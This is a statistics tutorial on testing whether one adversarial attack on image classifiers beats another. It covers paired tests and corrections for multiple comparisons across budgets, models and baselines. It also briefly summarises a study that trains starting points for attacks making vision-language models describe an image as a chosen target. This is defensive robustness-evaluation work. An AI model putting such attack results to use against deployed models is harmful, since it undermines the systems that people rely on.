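*Don't Waste the Noise* uses McNemar's test to compare a new attack with three older ones. The budget limits the average change per colour value to 4/255, and each colour value has its own cap, typically near 12/255, so the attack has to allocate its changes across the image. The new method uses the gradient on the clean image to map which pixels most affect the model's output. It then maximises cross-entropy plus a term that rewards changes to those pixels and penalises changes elsewhere.

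The baselines are APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, and PMA, which maximises the gap between the most probable wrong class and the right one. The new attack and the three baselines used the same images, budget and caps, with 50 steps and one restart. The table compares the new attack with the best baseline on each of ten models trained to resist attacks.

| Dataset and model | Images | Best baseline | New attack | Difference in points (95% interval) |
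|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 9,368 | 10.28% (APGD-DLR) | 17.98% | 7.70 (7.15 to 8.23) |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 7,500 | 12.80% (APGD-DLR) | 20.25% | 7.45 (6.85 to 8.05) |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-S12 | 9,006 | 17.03% (PMA, tied) | 22.52% | 5.49 (5.01 to 5.96) |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 7,383 | 28.44% (APGD-DLR) | 35.41% | 6.96 (6.31 to 7.57) |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-S12 | 6,734 | 30.83% (PMA) | 33.35% | 2.52 (2.00 to 3.06) |
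| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 7,522 | 25.38% (APGD-DLR) | 32.53% | 7.15 (6.57 to 7.78) |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 1,000 | 27.00% (PMA) | 42.90% | 15.90 (13.70 to 18.20) |
| ImageNet, Peng et al. | 1,000 | 37.20% (PMA) | 54.90% | 17.70 (15.30 to 20.00) |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-ConvStem | 1,000 | 34.10% (PMA) | 44.00% | 9.90 (8.10 to 12.00) |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 1,000 | 28.20% (PMA) | 36.00% | 7.80 (6.00 to 9.60) |

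Testing the new attack against each baseline on each model gives 30 exact McNemar tests. The authors applied a single Holm correction to all 30, which raises the p-values to allow for the number of tests. The differences range from 2.52 to 20.10 points, and the largest corrected p-value is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸. With p-values this small, using the mid-p version instead of the exact one would not change the conclusions.

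The authors emphasise the differences and intervals because, with so many images, tiny p-values are not very informative. For example, their new attack leads PMA by 7.80 points on Swin-L and by 2.52 points on the CIFAR-100 XCiT-S12. The smaller lead has the smaller p-value (1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ against 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸) because the CIFAR-100 test had almost seven times as many images.

The paper doesn't list the discordant counts, but a reader can work some of them out. On Swin-L, the new attack broke 78 more images than PMA, and a split of 84 to 6 reproduces both that difference and the reported p-value. On the CIFAR-100 XCiT-S12 model, undoing the Holm correction gives a split of 262 to 92.

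These results are good evidence that the new attack beats these three baselines at this budget. The extra gradient doesn't explain the lead, since replacing one of the 50 steps with it left the success rates unchanged. The map itself also seems to help. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded on 10.2% without the extra term, 14.2% with randomly shuffled maps and 19.6% with the real maps, so part of the gain comes from distributing the budget unevenly and part from putting it in the right places. The intervals account for the choice of images but not for variation between runs, because each attack had one restart and the experiment used one seed.

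The 30 tests do not make the new method the strongest attack, because they compare it only with those three baselines. In a separate comparison, the authors adapted ℓ1-APGD, a version of APGD designed for ℓ1 budgets, to the same limits. It did much better on all three models they tried:

| Model | New attack | Adapted ℓ1-APGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 17.98% | 32.55% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 32.53% | 49.19% |
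| ImageNet, Swin-L | 36.00% | 69.00% |

The paper reports no test for this comparison, but the gap is too large for one to matter. On the 1,000 Swin-L images, ℓ1-APGD broke 690 and the new attack broke 360. Even if the two sets overlapped as little as possible, ℓ1-APGD alone would have broken 640 images and the new attack alone 310, which is 10.7 standard deviations from an even split. The paper claims that guiding where the budget goes improves the kinds of attack used as baselines, and it explicitly does not claim to beat specialised ℓ1 attacks.

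### What success hides and what loss hides

Success and loss can favour different attacks, as the earlier ten-image example showed, because they draw on different images. The next example also has two classes, so the model answers wrongly once the cross-entropy passes 0.69:

| Image | Loss under A | Loss under B | Difference in loss | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | +0.50 | neither |
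| 2 | 0.70 | 0.68 | +0.02 | A only |
| 3 | 2.00 | 6.00 | −4.00 | both |

A succeeds on two of the three images and B on one, but B's average loss is higher by 1.16. McNemar's test would use only image 2, the one image where the attacks differ in success, although their losses there are almost equal. It would leave out A's progress on image 1, which stops short of the boundary, and B's extra loss on image 3, where the model is already wrong. Image 3 contributes more to the difference in average loss than the other two images together, and image 2 contributes almost nothing.

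Progress like that hidden on image 1 matters most when both attacks usually fail. On the CIFAR-10 WRN-94-16, the new attack and APGD-DLR must both have failed on at least 71% of the images, and McNemar's test does not measure how close either came. An attack that gets many images close to the boundary at one budget may well succeed on them at the next.

Comparing success rates also stops being useful when both attacks nearly always succeed. If each breaks 99% of 1,000 images, at most 20 pairs can be discordant. The loss may still differ a great deal, but that difference mostly reflects how confident the model is in its wrong answers, which rarely matters when measuring robustness.

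A researcher who cares only about progress up to the decision boundary can use the margin loss with every positive value replaced by zero. An attack then gains nothing from making a wrong answer more confident. The paired tests for loss still apply, but the many images that both attacks break will produce differences of zero. Reporting the other outcome alongside the primary one shows readers whether the ranking of the attacks depends on the choice.

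### Images that only the weaker attack breaks

McNemar's test helps a researcher who has to pick one attack, but someone measuring a model's worst-case robustness can run several and count an image as broken if any of them breaks it. In the example at the start of this section, A alone leaves the model with 50.0% robust accuracy. Adding B lowers this to 47.8%, because B breaks 22 images that A missed. This 2.2-point drop is larger than A's 1.8-point lead over B, even though B is significantly weaker.

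These 22 images need no significance test, because a single adversarial example within the budget proves that the model can be fooled on that image. A test or interval is needed only to generalize to new images. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for a single proportion, is 1.5% to 3.3% for the share of such images in the population. If B had fooled the model on no additional images out of 1,000, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%.

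In *Don't Waste the Noise*, the new attack broke 84 images on Swin-L that PMA did not, and PMA broke 6 that the new attack did not. Adding PMA to the new attack would therefore break another 0.6% of the images. On the CIFAR-100 XCiT-S12, PMA broke 92 images that the new attack did not, so adding it would gain 1.4 points, more than half of the new attack's lead. The p-values for the two comparisons are similar and don't reveal this difference. Success rates don't reveal how much one attack adds to another either. On Swin-L, the new attack succeeds on 36% of images and ℓ1-APGD on 69%, so adding the new attack to ℓ1-APGD could break anywhere from 0 to 310 more images. Papers should therefore report both discordant counts.

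Adding an attack cannot raise the measured robust accuracy, so B's 22 images need a baseline. A second run of A from new random starting points might also break images that the first run missed. A fair baseline therefore runs A again with the same computation that B used.

Suppose the second run of A breaks 15 new images, 5 of which are among B's 22. Running A and then B breaks 17 images that two runs of A miss, and two runs of A break 10 that A followed by B misses. The exact McNemar p-value for 17 against 10 is 0.25, so these data do not show that B is a better addition than another run of A.

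## Controlling errors across several budgets

Suppose the researcher with the ten differences at 4/255 runs the same two attacks on the same ten images at four more budgets. The exact Wilcoxon test gives these results:

| Budget | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller rank sum | 4 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Two-sided p | 0.0137 | 0.0039 | 0.0371 | 0.0098 | 0.557 |

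Attack A is ahead at the first four budgets. At 16/255 the smaller rank sum is within one standard deviation of 27.5, the value expected if the attacks are interchangeable, so the test shows no clear difference.

Four of the five p-values are below 0.05, but each test has a 5% risk of a false positive. If A and B were equally strong at all five budgets and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Whether the researcher needs to correct for this depends on the claim.

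### One budget, some budget or every budget

The claim "A is better at 8/255" requires only one test if the researcher chose 8/255 before seeing any results. The p-value is 0.0098, and the other four budgets don't affect it. If the researcher picked 8/255 because the result there looked good, the claim is that A is better at at least one of the five budgets.

The claim that A is better at one or more budgets needs a correction, because a false positive at any of the five budgets could produce it. The simplest correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. This gives 5 × 0.0039 ≈ 0.020, so the data still support the claim.

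The claim that A is better at every budget needs no correction for multiple testing, as long as the test at each budget has to favour A at the ordinary 5% level. If the claim is false, A is not better at one or more budgets, and the researcher can make the claim only if the tests at those budgets wrongly favour A, which happens at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test, and its p-value is the largest of the five individual p-values. Here that is 0.557, so the results do not support the claim.

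The every-budget claim needs no correction, but it is still hard to support. If each of five tests has 80% power, the chance that all five are significant is only 33% if the tests are independent, and at most 80% if they are strongly related. The claim also covers only the budgets tested. Its failure here doesn't show that B is as good as A at 16/255, because ten images are too few to show that.

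*Measured or Real?* (2026) applies a similar rule to comparisons of models under two measurement protocols. It certifies a winner only if the interval for the difference lies entirely on the same side of zero under both protocols. If the two intervals lie entirely on opposite sides of zero, it calls the result protocol-dependent. The equivalent for attacks would be attack A clearly winning at 2/255 and attack B clearly winning at 16/255. The paper's intervals are wider than an intersection–union test requires, because it uses one correction to cover all pairs of models on a benchmark and both kinds of verdict.

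### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) explains that without the correction, 100 independent tests would produce about five false positives by chance. With five budgets the threshold is 0.01, so Bonferroni rejects the null hypothesis at 2/255 and, narrowly, at 8/255.

The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false rejection among the tests. This probability is never more than the sum of the tests' individual probabilities of a false rejection. For five tests at the 0.01 level, that sum is at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. The bound holds however the tests depend on each other.

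Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni without adding any assumptions. *MARS* (2026), which proposes a new way to rank classifiers, sets out the steps for m tests:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, until the largest is compared with 0.05.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and reject only the hypotheses before it.

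The table applies this to the five budgets. The last column belongs to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, described below.

| Budget | p | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.0039 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| 8/255 | 0.0098 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 1/255 | 0.0137 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 4/255 | 0.0371 | 0.01 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |
| 16/255 | 0.557 | 0.01 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |
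| Rejections | | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Holm's thresholds can grow safely because the first true null hypothesis the procedure reaches always faces a strict enough threshold. Suppose the attacks are truly equal at k of the budgets. When the procedure reaches the first of these, none of the k has been rejected yet, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the k p-values to fall below 0.05/k, and by the Bonferroni argument this happens at most 5% of the time.

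Many papers report adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. Holm's method multiplies the sorted p-values by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. The adjusted values are 0.020, 0.039, 0.041, 0.074 and 0.557. *MARS* describes methods that show no significant difference after Holm's correction as "statistically similar", which overstates what a result like the 0.074 at 4/255 shows.

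Exact tests on small samples can make a correction impossible to pass. With six images, the smallest two-sided p-value the Wilcoxon test can give is 2/64, or 0.031. Holm's first threshold across five budgets is 0.05/5, or 0.01, so it can never reject anything. *EnvOS* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, works through a similar problem with 12 tests. When all eight discordant pairs favour one side, the exact p-value is 0.0078, but Holm's first threshold is 0.05/12, or 0.0042. The result can still pass if six other hypotheses with smaller p-values are rejected first, because six hypotheses then remain and the adjusted p-value is 6 × 0.0078 = 0.047.

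Confidence intervals also need a correction if readers will scan a plot for any budget where the interval excludes zero. For five budgets, the simplest solution is to draw 99% intervals, which together contain all five true differences at least 95% of the time. *Feedback Rounds and Query Costs in Sparse Product Pure Exploration* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to discordant pairs. For each comparison, it estimates the proportions of "A only" and "B only" pairs. Each proportion has an upper and a lower limit, so M comparisons have 4M limits, each with an error rate of 0.05/(4M). The paper reports Holm-adjusted McNemar tests beside these intervals. The tests and intervals can disagree, as they would at 1/255 in the example, where Holm rejects but an interval matching the Bonferroni threshold would include zero.

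### Benjamini–Hochberg

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives the rule:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the last position j at which the p-value is no larger than j × 0.05/m.
3. Reject the hypotheses at positions 1 to j.

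In the example, the fourth p-value is 0.0371 and its threshold is 0.04, so the procedure rejects at every budget except 16/255.

Unlike Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg doesn't stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If the first four p-values were all 0.037, the first three would exceed their thresholds but the fourth would pass, so Benjamini–Hochberg would reject all four hypotheses, while Holm would reject none.

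This extra power comes with a weaker guarantee. If the attacks are equal at every budget, any rejection is false, and the procedure limits the chance of one to 5%, as Holm does. But if A is truly better at many budgets, the procedure is also more likely to reject at the others. This is reasonable for a search through hundreds of combinations of models and attacks, where a few false positives do little harm. With five budgets, readers will probably treat each result as a separate finding, so Holm is the better choice.

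*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of correction can matter with more tests. It combined several indicators into a score and tested 63 weightings of them on one dataset, for several models. Without correction, between 84.1% and 90.5% of the weightings were significant. The range fell to 65.1–84.1% under Holm but did not change under Benjamini–Hochberg.

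*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* says that the procedure relies on independent tests, but the guarantee also holds under some forms of positive dependence. A more conservative version, which works under any dependence, divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28. In the example, it rejects only at 2/255.

### Testing in a fixed order

A fixed sequence lets a researcher test each budget at the full 5% level:

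1. Choose the order of the budgets before seeing any results.
2. Test the first budget at the 5% level.
3. If the test rejects, test the next budget at the 5% level. Otherwise stop, and claim nothing about the remaining budgets.

The procedure stops the first time a test doesn't reject, so it can make a false rejection only if it rejects at the first budget where the attacks are equal. The test at that budget rejects at most 5% of the time.

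Suppose the researcher tests 8/255 first, a common budget for colour images, then 4/255, 2/255, 1/255 and finally 16/255. The p-values, in that order, are 0.0098, 0.0371, 0.0039, 0.0137 and 0.557, so the first four tests reject. If the researcher starts at 16/255 instead, the first test does not reject and the procedure stops there with no rejections, even though the p-value at 2/255 is 0.0039.

FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance for drug trials that measure several outcomes, includes a section on fixed sequences. The order has to be fixed in advance, because a researcher who sorted the budgets by p-value first would reject the same hypotheses as an uncorrected analysis. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, FDA warned more generally in the draft guidance that after a trial fails on its planned outcomes, the choice of further analyses can be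 "influenced by a desire for success".

The fallback method reduces the risk of a bad first choice. It gives each budget its own share of the 5%, and a budget that rejects passes its share to the next in line. Suppose the order runs down from 16/255 and each budget starts with 1%:

| Budget | Level available | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 0.01 | 0.557 | fails, passes nothing on |
| 8/255 | 0.01 | 0.0098 | rejects, passes on 0.01 |
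| 4/255 | 0.02 | 0.0371 | fails, passes nothing on |
| 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.0039 | rejects, passes on 0.01 |
| 1/255 | 0.02 | 0.0137 | rejects |

The method rejects at three budgets, whereas the strict sequence in the same order rejects at none. Bonferroni, Holm, fixed sequences and the fallback method are all special cases of one graphical approach, as BIO, a biotechnology trade group, pointed out in its comments on the draft guidance. They differ in how they divide the 5% at the start and where each share goes after a rejection. Bonferroni never reassigns a share, Holm divides it equally among the remaining tests, and a fixed sequence gives the whole 5% to one test at a time.

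### The same images at neighbouring budgets

The 23% figure for five uncorrected tests relies on the tests being independent, but all five use the same images. If A finds a better perturbation than B on an image at 4/255, it will often do so at 8/255 too. A sample that happens to contain many images that suit A will therefore favour A at several budgets.

The next table shows the effect for five normally distributed test statistics when every pair has the same correlation. The last column gives how many standard errors a difference must exceed to count as significant with the family-wise error rate held at 5%. Bonferroni requires 2.58 in every row.

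| Correlation between tests | Chance of any false rejection, uncorrected | Threshold needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 2.57 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 2.51 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 |

Correlation between the tests makes Bonferroni and Holm stricter than necessary, but moderate correlation reduces false positives only slightly. *False Positives and Other Statistical Errors in Standard Analyses of Eye Movements* (2015) studied tests on four related measures of how people read. When there was no real effect, at least one of the four tests was significant 15% of the time, compared with 18.5% for independent tests. Bonferroni reduced the 15% to 4.2%.

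In the same study, two or more of the four measures gave a false positive 3.9% of the time, compared with 1.4% for four independent tests. False positives on related measures tend to occur together, so significant results at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 are not three separate confirmations and may all come from the same few images.

Some researchers in that field believe an effect only if at least two measures show it. This rule worked well with four measures, but it isn't guaranteed to control false positives in general. With five tests that depend on each other in an unfavourable way, two or more could be false positives up to 12.5% of the time, and this limit rises with each extra test.

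### The Westfall–Young procedure

The Westfall–Young procedure estimates the dependence from the data and corrects only as much as necessary. It extends the sign-flip test to several budgets:

1. Compute a test statistic at each budget on a common scale, such as the absolute value of t.
2. Toss a coin for each image. If it lands tails, reverse the sign of that image's paired difference at all five budgets.
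3. Recompute the five statistics and record only the largest.
4. Repeat this, for example, 9,999 times, and add the largest statistic from the original data to the list.
5. The adjusted p-value for each budget is the share of the 10,000 recorded values that are at least as large as that budget's original statistic.

Flipping an image's results at all budgets together preserves the relationship between budgets. Randomly flipping them separately at each budget would simulate independent tests, and the correction would be nearly as strict as Bonferroni.

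In the extreme case where A beats B on all six images at all five budgets, the exact Wilcoxon p-value at each budget is 2/64, or 0.031, and Holm raises all five to 0.156. The procedure instead flips the signs of each image's differences at all budgets together, which can be done in 64 ways. If some images flip and others don't, every budget has both positive and negative differences, so its result is less extreme than the original. Only flipping none or all of the images gives a result as extreme as the original. The adjusted p-value at every budget is therefore 2/64, the same as the unadjusted one.

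A step-down version gains more power in the same way as Holm. After rejecting at the budget with the strongest result, it drops that budget and takes the largest statistic among the rest. In the original example, it would reject at 2/255, 8/255 and 1/255, because with these tests it rejects wherever Holm does. That leaves 4/255 and 16/255. The adjusted p-value at 4/255 would lie between 0.037 and 0.074, depending on how closely the results at these two budgets are related. At each of them, 38 of the 1,024 sign patterns give a p-value of 0.0371 or less. A would be significantly better at 4/255 if the two sets of 38 shared at least 26 patterns. The overlap can't be calculated from the five p-values, so the researcher needs the individual differences.

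*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall--Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) shows that, under some conditions, the procedure's threshold approaches the one you would use if you knew the true dependence. False rejections are simplest to control when the attacks are equal at all budgets. If they differ at some, the guarantee usually relies on subset pivotality, which here means that the joint behaviour of the tests at budgets where the attacks are equal doesn't depend on whether they differ at other budgets. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) notes that a weaker form of this condition is enough when the procedure uses the largest statistic.

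At the budgets where the attacks are equal, sign-flipping also requires the differences to be jointly symmetric, meaning that reversing the signs of all of an image's differences at once does not change their joint distribution. If the differences are skewed, the procedure needs a large sample, as the sign-flip test does at one budget. The same approach can produce confidence intervals, with one threshold replacing 1.96 at every budget. *Measured or Real?* uses a single threshold of this kind for all the intervals on a benchmark.

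### Which tests belong in the family

Five budgets, four models, three baselines and two outcomes produce 120 tests. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0004, so even a perfect result for A on ten images, with a p-value of 0.002, would not be significant. Correcting across all the tests together is often stricter than the claim requires, but correcting each row of a table separately may be too lenient.

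*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* groups tests "by their claims, not by convenience", which is a good rule. All the tests that could have produced a claim belong in the same family. If a paper will claim that a new attack beats APGD at some budget on some model, the family includes every budget and model it tried. If either loss or success could have supported that claim, the family includes the tests on both outcomes. A claim that the attack beats every baseline at 8/255 on every model requires every one of those tests to pass, each at the uncorrected significance level.

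The choice of which tests to group into a family can change whether a result is significant. *After the Fix* (2026), which tests whether agents benefit from corrected records of earlier attempts, reports one comparison with a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.025 in its family of six tests and 0.075 among all 24. The paper notes that significance depends on the scope. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (2026) used families fixed in a written protocol before the outcomes were known, and reports that pooling all 223 planned tests into one family would change 26 conclusions.

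Researchers can often avoid this difficulty by naming one main test. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports its primary outcome without correction and applies the Holm correction to the other outcomes, grouped into families that each cover one comparison in one area of measurement. An attack paper could make 8/255 its primary budget and correct the tests at the other budgets as a second family. A single summary over all budgets, covered in the next section, also needs only one test.

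If a researcher wants results for each model as well as each budget, the tests can form a tree. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) tests groups of units in a neural network, and tests a single unit only if every group containing it gave a significant result. In its simulations, this kept the family-wise error rate close to the intended level, whereas choosing the highest-scoring units without a test almost always included at least one wrong unit. To compare attacks, a researcher could first test the difference between attacks for each model, averaged over the budgets, and then test individual budgets only for models where that average difference was significant.

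Checks that are supposed to show no difference should stay out of the family of tests being corrected. For example, a researcher might run two copies of the same attack to confirm that the software reports no difference between them. A correction would make that check easier to pass, which defeats its purpose. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* excludes tests of its own measuring instrument from the family for this reason.

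Correcting for multiple comparisons cannot fix flaws in the individual p-values, whichever family of tests is chosen. Itzhakev and colleagues applied Holm's correction to all their p-values, but their tests had ignored the pairs, and the correction could not recover the precision lost as a result.

### Forty-two tests with a correction

In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a network, SPARK, to produce starting points for attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The attacks change a source image so that a model describes it as if it were a chosen target image. Another language model scores the similarity of the descriptions from 0 to 1, and an attack succeeds if the score is at least 0.5.

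One study compared the results of running an existing attack, PRAFAttack, from random starting points and from SPARK's. It used the same 3,000 pairs of source and target images in three configurations, two tested on six models and one on nine. For each of the 21 combinations of configuration and model, it ran an exact McNemar test for success and a paired t-test for the score, then applied one Holm correction to all 42 tests.

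Without correction, 41 of the 42 tests are significant. After Holm, 39 are. The three that are not significant all come from the configuration with 600 optimisation steps:

| Model and outcome at 600 steps | Difference | p | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4, success | +2.00 points | 0.0270 | 0.0809 |
| InternVL3.5, success | +1.73 points | 0.0444 | 0.0888 |
| Phi4, score | +0.0076 | 0.0767 | 0.0888 |

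The two results for success would still not be significant if Holm covered only the six success tests at 600 steps, since both would have an adjusted p-value of 0.054. Bonferroni over all 42 tests would leave 37 significant results, and Benjamini–Hochberg would leave 41.

The type of claim matters more here than the type of correction. All 21 success tests have uncorrected p-values below 0.05, so an intersection–union test supports the claim that SPARK raises the success rate on every model in every configuration. That claim would have needed no correction if the researchers had planned to report either all 21 improvements or none. Holm is the right choice for researchers who would also report a partial result, such as 19 improvements out of 21. The equivalent claim about scores fails with or without correction because of Phi4.

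The 42 tests cover models, configurations and outcomes, but only one budget, 16/255. At 8/255, SPARK raised average success from 22.5% to 25.4% in a separate experiment. A claim of improvement at both budgets would also need a test at 8/255.

### Fifteen tests without one

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) ranks six attacks by how much they change a network's local linear behaviour relative to its outputs. It tests the five gaps between adjacent attacks in the ranking on each of three networks, for a total of 15 tests. A gap counts as resolved only if two 95% bootstrap intervals both exclude zero, one that uses the pairing between images and one that does not. All five gaps were resolved on each of two networks, but only two of the five on the third.

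Armenta reported that he did not correct for the 15 tests. He calculated that if there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the family-wise error rate would approach 1 − 0.95¹⁵, about 54%. His reason for not correcting was that requiring both intervals to exclude zero already makes each test stricter by an unknown amount, so a further correction would give a number he could not interpret.

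That reason is not very convincing. Corrections work with tests that are stricter than their stated level. If each gap has at most a 5% chance of a false positive, replacing the 95% intervals with 99.67% intervals limits the family-wise error rate to 5% across all 15 gaps. The true rate might be well below 5%, but the guarantee would still hold.

Armenta's disclosure is still useful. If all the attacks were equal, fewer than one of the 15 gaps would be resolved on average, so the 12 resolved gaps are very unlikely to all be false. But readers can't tell whether one or two of them are. The claim that all six attacks rank in one particular order on a network would need no correction if he had fixed the order beforehand, but he seems to have taken it from the same data he used for the tests.

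### The case against correcting

*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that researchers often correct for multiple testing when they shouldn't. A correction is appropriate for a claim about a whole set of hypotheses, such as "attack A is better at one or more budgets". The paper argues that if researchers instead make five separate claims, one for each budget, each test already has the right error rate for its own claim, even if all five use the same data.

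This is correct for a reader who cares only about 8/255 and would have looked at that result whatever the others showed. But few people read an attack paper that way, and authors usually put their strongest results in the abstract. If they always report the budget with the smallest p-value, their headline result will be a false difference up to 23% of the time when the two attacks are equally effective.

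*An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) makes a more practical objection to Holm. Under Holm, whether two methods differ significantly depends on which other methods are in the study, so researchers can change the result by adding or removing other methods. The paper argues for controlling the error rate for each pair separately.

The five budgets show that this concern is justified, because the results at 4/255 and 8/255 can change while the data at those budgets stay the same. If the researcher leaves out 16/255, where A showed no clear advantage, Holm rejects at all four remaining budgets, including 4/255. If the researcher instead adds five more budgets with large p-values, Holm rejects only at 2/255 and no longer at 8/255.

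But testing without a correction is also open to manipulation, because a researcher can keep adding budgets until one gives a significant result. With 20 independent tests of two equal attacks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Choosing the family of tests before seeing the results prevents both problems.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) corrected for all pairwise comparisons between its language models, even though one result lost significance. It used McNemar tests, and one model differed from DeepSeek with p = 0.0129. With three models there were three comparisons, and the result passed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0167. Adding a fourth model raised the number of comparisons to six and lowered the threshold to 0.0083, so the result no longer passed. Restricting the family to the three comparisons with DeepSeek would have made it significant again, but the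 paper rejected this option because a correction is meant to prevent researchers from choosing a family after seeing which one preserves the result.

Papers should print the uncorrected p-values next to the adjusted ones, because people will still disagree about which tests belong in the family. Shahgir and colleagues did this for all 42 tests, so a reader can recalculate their results for a smaller family or a different correction in a few minutes.

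## Using one test for the whole budget range

A researcher who combines the budgets into one number per image needs only one test, so no correction for multiple comparisons is needed. The image is still the unit of analysis, and any paired test that works for a single budget still works. Choosing the number is difficult because two reasonable summaries of the same results can favour different attacks.

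### A weighted sum of differences

Write d_ik for the paired difference in loss (A minus B) on image i at budget ε_k. The simplest summary is a weighted sum over the budgets,

D_i = Σ w_k d_ik,

with weights w_k that add up to 1. A paired t-test on the D_i tests whether A's weighted average advantage is zero. The researcher doesn't have to estimate how strongly the budgets are correlated, because the spread of the D_i already reflects it.

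Suppose the mean differences at five budgets run from +0.2 at 1/255 to −0.2 at 16/255. The table compares three sets of weights. The last two sets come from the area under a plot of the difference against the budget, so each budget's weight is half the distance between its neighbours (or, at the ends, half the distance to its only neighbour) divided by the width of the whole range.

| | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Weighted average |
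|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | |
| Equal weights | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | +0.040 |
| Area, log scale | 12.5% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 12.5% | +0.050 |
| Area, ordinary scale | 3.3% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 26.7% | −0.047 |

A is ahead with the first two sets of weights. B is ahead with the third, which puts two-thirds of the weight on the two largest budgets.

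The result also depends on which budgets are tested. If the researcher adds 12/255 and the difference there is −0.2, the equally weighted average falls from +0.040 to zero. The area on the ordinary scale changes less, from −0.047 to −0.060, because the new budget takes its weight from its neighbours. But the area depends heavily on where the range ends. If the range ends at 8/255, the area-based average is +0.071 and A is ahead.

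Researchers therefore need to fix the range, the budgets and the weights before they see any results. Even with equal weights, large budgets can dominate the sum, because differences in cross-entropy are often larger there.

### Curves that cross

A sum can also hide a large effect. Here are four images at three budgets:

| Image | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Sum | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
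| 1 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.15 |
| 3 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.25 |
| Mean | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.25 |

The sums average zero, so a t-test on them gives p = 1. Yet A is ahead on every image at 2/255 (p = 0.016), and B is ahead on every image at 8/255 (p = 0.005). The two attacks are equal on average over these budgets, but someone choosing an attack for 8/255 would be badly misled by that average.

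Crossing curves are common in practice. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) built 576 attacks by recombining the parts of known ones in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, and none was the strongest at every budget. Curves for defended models cross as well. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) found that one defence can hold up better than another against an attack at one budget and worse at a different budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking when the ℓ2 budget varied on CIFAR-10.

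### Testing whether the advantage changes

A second test uses the slopes in the last column of the table. Each image's slope is the change in A's advantage per doubling of the budget, which for three budgets is half the difference between the last value and the first. The four slopes have a mean of −0.25 and a standard error of 0.041, so t = −6.1 and p = 0.009. This is clear evidence that A's advantage changes with the budget, although testing the average advantage on the same data gave p = 1.

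A mixed model does the same job and also copes with images that are missing some budgets:

d_ik = β0 + β1·log ε_k + u_i + e_ik.

The first two terms give the average advantage at budget ε_k. The third, u_i, is how much larger or smaller A's advantage is on image i than on the average image, at every budget, and e_ik is the residual. With logarithms to base 2, β1 is the change in the advantage per doubling of the budget, and the test is whether β1 = 0. Subtracting the average log budget from each log ε_k first makes β0 the average advantage over the budgets tested. Without that step, β0 is the advantage at ε = 1, which is usually far outside the range.

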